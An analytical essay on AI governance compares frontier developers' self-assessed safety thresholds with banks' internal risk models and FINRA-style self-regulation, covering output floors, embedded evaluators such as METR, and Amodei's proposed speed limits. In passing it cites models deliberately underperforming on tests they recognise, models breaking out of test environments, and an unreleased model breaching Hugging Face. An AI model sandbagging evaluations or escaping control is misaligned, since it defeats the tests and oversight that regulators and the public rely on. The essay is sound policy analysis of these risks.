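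They also argue that rules for AI have to change quickly. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and no legislature could have kept up. It had earlier found that its most accurate tests changed too often for advance approval to be practical, even by its own board. This is a strong argument against writing particular tests into law, but a weaker one for letting the developer decide whether it has passed, since an outside body could also update its tests without new legislation.

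The best reason for caution about common standards is that the tests are still immature. Anthropic concluded in 2024 that evaluation science was not yet advanced enough to determine how large a safety margin a model needs. A regulator that set a passing score today might choose one that harmless models fail or dangerous models pass, and companies would then train their models with that score in mind. Letting several developers try different methods could show which ones work, if they publish enough for others to compare them.

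When tests are uncertain, more depends on judgement, and so on who exercises it. Anthropic's own policy acknowledges that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. It concludes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is adequate. On that view, self-set thresholds are a stopgap until such bodies exist.

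## Where the comparison between banks and AI developers holds and fails

Few outside bodies yet have the power to judge AI developers' safety work, and many of the people designing such bodies have looked to finance for a model. Some want rules for AI similar to bank capital rules, while others want an industry regulator like the one American stockbrokers have.

### Who makes the comparison

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, makes a detailed comparison with bank capital rules. Each model that a developer uses internally would get a score that plays the part of RWA:

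score = training compute × autonomy × reach.

Autonomy is how freely the model can act, and reach is how many systems and users it could affect if it went wrong. Both range from 0 to 1, with 1 for the most autonomous or most widely used system in the industry. If a model scored high, its developer would have to test it more, limit its tools more tightly or deploy it more slowly.

Mehta expects developers to game the score and calls the parallel with banks "exact". Mehta's proposed remedy copies the output floor used for banks. Any trained evaluator would use standard tables to assign values for autonomy and reach, and developers would publish both their own score and the standard one. The formula certainly needs some such protection, because errors in its inputs multiply. A developer that reports both autonomy and reach a quarter too low gets a score 44% too low.

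Calling the parallel "exact" overstates it, though. The studies of bank loans found clear understatement of risk in some samples and little in others, and none had direct evidence of why a bank chose its estimates. Mehta's paper contains no data on AI developers, so it can show only that they would have a similar incentive.

Most other writers compare AI developers to brokers. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body funded by its members, writes and enforces rules for American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In April, *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) proposed a similar body for AI. Thomas acknowledged in a forum post, *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, that many details were still missing. Google DeepMind's chief executive,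 Demis Hassabis, published his own proposal for such a body on 14 July. According to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, Bloomberg reported three days later that the White House was reviewing another proposal.

Others use financial history as a warning. *Financial Crises Teach Us ...* (Steele, 2026), published by the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, concludes that self-regulatory bodies could be part of AI regulation but never all of it. *FDR's lesson for AI regulation* (Gruver, 2026) likens today's largely unregulated AI industry to finance in the 1930s. *Perspective on Risk* (Peters, 2026), a risk management newsletter, also draws parallels with financial regulation.

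These arguments confuse whether a company will measure its own risk fairly with whether an industry should write its own rules. The evidence on banks' internal models, including the German default estimates, bears directly on the first question but very little on the second. A FINRA-style body could leave all the testing to developers or take it away from them. A government could also write every capability threshold itself and still let developers do the measuring, which would be close to Basel II.

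### Lenient testing

Banks can lower their capital requirements by understating the risk of their loans, and an AI developer can similarly understate what its model can do by testing it less thoroughly. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of attempts. A team that makes 10 attempts has a 40% chance of seeing at least one success, and a team that makes 100 has a 99% chance. Both teams could report their results honestly. If a success would delay a valuable release, the company has a reason to prefer the shorter test.

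Some of the AI developers' known mistakes worked in their favor. Anthropic's early tests sometimes left out step-by-step reasoning, which could make a model look weaker than it was, and OpenAI underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face. Thomas writes that OpenAI cut its pre-release testing time because of competition. But both companies have also made expensive decisions in favor of caution. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards before it had proof that it needed them, and OpenAI put Astra in its own highest category.

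This is some evidence of weak testing, but not of testing that gets weaker when the stakes rise. Researchers could look for that pattern in banks because two banks often had to rate the same borrower. In AI, a developer and an outsider could test the same models to see whether the gap between their results grows as a model approaches a threshold. METR's disagreement with Anthropic about its early-warning threshold is one such comparison, but it would take many more to establish a bias.

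### Use inside the company

Before 2008, banks moved assets into conduits, where they barely counted toward capital requirements. Similarly, an AI developer can keep a model inside the company, where rules on product releases do not apply. Mehta designed the scoring scheme for internal models partly because these models are often a company's most capable and are among the least regulated.

The companies' own rules create this incentive. OpenAI requires safeguards for a model at the High level only before release, so it can use the model internally for a lot of work before it has to finish the safeguards.

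The Hugging Face breach involved an unreleased model, but it does not show arbitrage, because developers would use new models internally before release even if there were no rules. Keeping a model internal also reduces some risks. A terrorist cannot ask it for help, although it might still escape control or someone might steal it. With conduits, the telling evidence of arbitrage was that banks preferred the kind of guarantee that required less capital. Comparable evidence in AI would be a developer delaying a release to avoid the safeguards while relying on the model just as heavily. The breach is not such a case, so the evidence here shows only an opportunity and a motive for arbitrage.

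### Building just below a threshold

A bank can also pick assets that are riskier than their risk weights imply. The closest AI counterpart is a model kept just below a rule's threshold. If a rule applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), a developer could stop at 9 × 10²⁵. If the rule used a test score, the developer could remove enough biology from the training data for the model to score slightly below the threshold.

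A developer that removes dangerous knowledge from a model to avoid a safeguard has roughly achieved the safeguard's purpose. The removal is arbitrage if the model is still about as dangerous, perhaps because users can supply the missing knowledge in a few documents.

Mehta warns that fixed thresholds invite such behaviour and prefers requirements that change with the pace of progress, but gives no example of an AI developer behaving this way. Researchers could look for an unusual cluster of models just under a compute threshold, as economists look for people who report incomes just under a tax bracket. With so few frontier models, a cluster would be hard to tell from coincidence.

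Developers can also take the easier option of changing the thresholds themselves. Anthropic's changes to its threshold definitions may all have been sensible, but no bank could have changed the definition of a 50% risk weight.

### Which way the differences cut

There is more reason to worry about AI developers than about banks, because developers write their own thresholds. Under Basel II, regulators fixed the formula and the confidence level, and banks supplied only some of the inputs. Two differences partly offset this. A bank saves some capital with any cut in a probability of default (PD), whereas a developer gains from a low result only when its model is near a threshold. Everyone can also see a change to a published threshold, while the low German PDs came to light only when researchers combined the loan records of many banks.

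Estimates of default risk are also much easier to check against outcomes than estimates of catastrophe risk. A bank with 10,000 loans and a PD of 1% should see about 100 defaults in an average year. Suppose five AI developers each run a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, independently of one another. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 60%. If each developer's risk were ten times smaller, it would be about 95%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore do little to show which estimate was right.

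That is a reason not to trust a developer's low estimate of risk, because experience is unlikely to show in time that the estimate is wrong. It is nearly as strong a reason to doubt a regulator that claims to know the right threshold. Banking has the same problem with extreme losses, because the IRB formula tries to estimate losses in the worst year in a thousand. Smaller AI failures, such as successful jailbreaks and models that break out of their test environments, are more common, and regulators could count those.

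Banks all measure risk in dollars, and a standardised approach gives a second figure for every loan. AI developers have no common unit or standard method, so nobody can yet say that one company's safeguards amount to 60% of what another method would require. Mehta admits that capability is not a quantity on a balance sheet and that there is no accounting identity to audit. The lack of a common measure is the biggest practical obstacle to copying the output floor from banking. It doesn't justify self-set thresholds, though, because outsiders also have less to compare those thresholds with.

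Bank supervisors have legal powers that AI evaluators mostly lack. They can reject a model, demand more capital and inspect a bank's records. According to Mehta, the US government's main AI-testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has no mandate to make developers report incidents. Officials can still act when they want to. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) recounts how the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable its Fable 5 model, and how the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Both restrictions ended after informal negotiations. A company may fear this kind of power but still have little idea what it has to do. A self-assessed standard depends more on the company's good faith when the supervisor is weaker and less predictable, so this difference also makes AI the harder case.

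One point in the developers' favour is that they can update their tests faster than a regulator could approve them in a review like the ECB's. That review of banks' models took five years, and an AI company would replace its models many times in that period. But this pace also gives outsiders less time to correct a bad result before the company uses the model to build the next one.

An AI model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test. Mehta cites research in which models deliberately did worse on tests that they recognised. Banking has no real equivalent, because a mortgage's risk does not change when an examiner looks at it. Such behaviour undermines everyone's tests, including any common test imposed by a regulator. It also complicates the charge of bias, because an honest developer could get a low result from a model that was deliberately underperforming. Evaluators therefore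 need to see the model's ordinary work and internal workings as well as its test results.

### Capital and safeguards

Capital pays for losses, while a safeguard is supposed to prevent them. Some people have suggested that AI developers should hold capital against the risk that their models misbehave. That might work for fraud or a broken computer system, where money can repair most of the damage, but it would not undo a pandemic. Mehta points out that central banks can lend to the financial system when capital buffers fail, and that no similar rescue exists for an AI system that has got out of control. A bank's lenders also continuously reprice its risk, but markets do not do this for AI developers. Underestimating risk could therefore do more harm in AI than in banking, which is an argument for a larger margin of safety.

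The comparison holds very well for limited liability. Thomas points out that AI developers, like the shareholders of a thinly capitalised bank, will discount losses they could not pay for. The developers' owners and employees might die in a bad enough catastrophe, which gives them a reason for care that a bank's shareholders do not have. But each company would bear only a tiny part of the total harm and would keep most of the profit from moving first.

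Mehta also considers a harsher objection, that copying Basel would give people false confidence because its ratios and buffers would come without the conditions that make them work. Mehta's answer is to treat the scores as measurements to test in exercises before anyone relies on them. That is reasonable, but it means the scheme is still some way from being a usable rule.

### A hypothetical floor

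The natural counterpart of the output floor is a common test that triggers minimum safeguards whatever the developer concludes. In a hypothetical version, an independent laboratory keeps a secret set of tasks related to biological weapons. Any model that scores 60% or more must have both filters that block dangerous requests and tight security for its weights. A developer must also apply these safeguards if its own assessment calls for them, even if the model scores lower.

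| Model | Developer's own conclusion | Score on the common test | Safeguards without the floor | Safeguards with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Below its threshold | 45% | Basic | Basic |
| B | Below its threshold | 70% | Basic | Strong |
| C | Above its threshold | 55% | Strong | Strong |
| D | Below its threshold | 59% | Basic | Basic |

The floor changes the outcome only for model B. It also removes the developer's reason to defend a lenient assessment of B, since the developer has to put the safeguards in place anyway. The output floor has much the same effect on a bank.

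A developer could game the floor. Suppose Model D would score 70% at full ability. The developer might submit a version that refuses many of the tasks, or withhold the tools the model needs to do well. The model might also recognise the test and underperform. Unlike in an ordinary exam, everyone involved may prefer a low score. The laboratory would have to test a version that does not refuse and work hard to bring out its full ability. Even then, a developer could divide the dangerous knowledge between two models that score 50% each and leave customers to combine them.

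The floor could also require safeguards that a model doesn't need. Model B might be a superb tutor in textbook biology but unable to solve the practical problems that defeat amateurs. If its filters wrongly blocked one in 200 of its 2 million weekly conversations, they would interrupt 10,000 a week. If the safeguards cost $10 million a year, they would take 0.05% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion a year but 25% for one that earns $40 million, and the smaller company might drop the product.

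A test about biology also provides no information about cyberattacks. Leaving a danger out of the common test would amount to treating it as riskless, like giving Greek bonds a risk weight of zero.

Thomas describes a gentler version, in which a developer whose model scores high on a common biological test must submit the results of further tests before release. That would spare the harmless tutor, but the outcome would depend more on who judges those results.

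The tester also needs enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticizes a proposed framework on this point. Under the framework, CAISI must evaluate frontier models before release but cannot block them, and developers may release a model if CAISI misses a deadline. If developers submitted ten models in a quarter and CAISI could finish testing only six, the other four could be released without a completed test.

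### Several teams, one model

Supervisors compared banks' models by asking the banks to assess the same hypothetical portfolio. Several teams could similarly test the same AI model, and in one respect their results would be easier to interpret. When two banks report different probabilities of default for a company, either could be right. But if one team gets an AI model to complete a dangerous task and two others fail, the model can do it, so the most alarming result should usually count for more than the average.

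Suppose three teams each have a 70% chance of finding a dangerous ability that the model has. If their methods are independent, the chance that all three miss it is less than 3%. If they all use the same prompts and software, they are likely to fail together, and that chance is closer to 30%. So using different methods matters more than having many teams.

*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Elon Musk wants rival companies to be the testers. Rivals have the skill and no reason to go easy on a competitor, but they do have reason to exaggerate what they find and to learn as much as possible about the competitor's product. Asking them for a repeatable demonstration would deal with most of the exaggeration, but it would not stop them from learning the competitor's secrets.

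### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) to giving outside evaluators employee-level access. He cited the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks as a precedent. Anthropic also compared the evaluators to resident bank examiners when it put the plan into effect in October. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the six have company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices.

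Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Outsiders who see this material can report their conclusions instead. The value of an hour of testing depends heavily on the tester's access. One of Mehta's formulas, which uses placeholder weights, counts an hour by an independent tester as 0.2 if they can only send the model ordinary requests and as 1 if they have full access to its internals.

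The comparison with bank examiners fails on authority. An examiner works for a public body that can demand documents and forbid the use of a model, whereas METR takes part at Anthropic's invitation. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too little independence, and Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared centre that also hosts some of them.

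Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions. Anthropic said the redactions in the November assessment protected information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly where the gaps are, but they cannot judge whether every redaction was necessary.

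Gyges is right about authority but goes too far in dismissing METR as a check. METR used its access to say publicly that Anthropic might already have crossed its early-warning threshold, which an outsider without access could not have said with much confidence. Formal authority does not guarantee attention either. JPMorgan's supervisors had ample power, but they objected to the model that understated the risk of the London Whale trades only after the bank had lost the money.

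OpenAI's four outside assessors, announced in November, are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. METR now works inside both companies, so it could in principle apply the same methods to each and compare the results. But a blind spot in those methods would affect both assessments.

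These arrangements are voluntary. Rubio-Licht reports that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require developers to have embedded evaluators. In the same article, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" by themselves. She wants common measurement standards and a duty for companies to fix the faults testers find, and she mentions finance and aviation as industries where third-party assessment has disappointed before.

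### A FINRA for AI

An industry body with legal force could impose such a duty. In Thomas's design, frontier developers would have to join, and the body would write safety rules that take effect once a government supervisor approves them. Its staff would examine developers' practices from data selection to monitoring after release. Models, including those used only inside the company, would have to pass safety evaluations before use. The supervisor could order the body to propose a rule by a deadline, and could write the rule itself if the body's response was inadequate.

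This would change the answers to all four questions about who writes, measures, checks and decides. It would also address a problem that better measurement cannot solve, which is that a developer that adds a costly safeguard today may lose customers to one that does not. If every developer has to add it, none falls behind. Developers cannot simply agree among themselves to do so, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. *Governing AI Without Agencies* treats that as the central legal limit on self-regulation, and Thomas wants Congress to write an exception.

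The obvious danger is capture, in which the regulator serves the companies it regulates. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, while Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen, each with far more influence. He would give independent members two or three more board seats than the industry, much as FINRA now has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. The body's engineers might cost about $1 million a year each, and he would fund it through a charge on companies that supply computing power, so that no single developer could threaten its budget.

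Whether a majority of two is enough depends on who picks the independents. Thomas would require a candidate to win over both the industry's governors and the existing independents. That should produce independents the industry respects, but it also lets the industry block any candidate it fears.

The Cato Institute doubts that such a body could stay private. Congress gave stock exchanges wide freedom to govern themselves in 1934 but expanded the SEC's power over them in 1975, after self-regulation had left gaps. The courts also require close public control over a private body that can shut a company out of a market. More control brings back the delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid. The institute prefers several specialised bodies, one for cyber risks and another for biological ones, each under an existing agency, with CAISI setting a minimum standard for all their tests. It recognises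 that developers might then shop around for the most lenient body. A model that can write both malware and pathogen recipes would also be hard to assign to a single body.

The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) supports a FINRA for AI, although a year earlier the same publication had published an attack on FINRA as an unaccountable "administrative state inside the administrative state". The article makes an exception for AI because ordinary federal rulemaking is so slow.

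Mehta warns that small developers may be unable to afford heavy compliance costs, and would scale requirements to a developer's capability. In his April article, Thomas replied in effect that a company able to spend billions of dollars training a frontier model can afford the paperwork. That is fair for frontier developers, but his later design would also make companies that deploy foreign open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, responsible for safety testing, and many of those companies would be small. He proposes a public register of models that the government has already tested, which would remove much of the cost if the government kept it up to date. He also concedes that established developers would want to draw the membership boundary to suit themselves, so he would let the supervisor draw it.

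### Amodei's speed limits

Amodei has moved away from the financial model towards direct regulation. In June, he compared frontier models to airliners and called for binding tests like those the Federal Aviation Administration requires. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. The government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

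The waiting period resembles the leverage ratio because it would apply whether a model looked safe or dangerous, so a developer could not shorten it by reporting less risk. This is valuable when nobody trusts the measurements. It also shares the leverage ratio's drawback, since it would delay a harmless model for as long as a dangerous one.

It would still need a measure of which models count as "much stronger". If the threshold were a 20% improvement on some common test, a developer could avoid the wait by making two 15% improvements, which together come to about 32%. Measuring improvement from the last model that completed a waiting period could close that gap, if an outsider did the measuring.

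*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception of Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic as chilly. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture". Anthropic could gain from rules that it can afford more easily than a new competitor can. But the plan would also let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs, which a company seeking only an advantage would be unlikely to offer. Banks lobbied for internal models partly because the models would lower their capital requirements, but that did not make every argument for the models wrong. A law's details, especially its size threshold and who does the testing, are better evidence of whom it favours than the identity of its sponsor.
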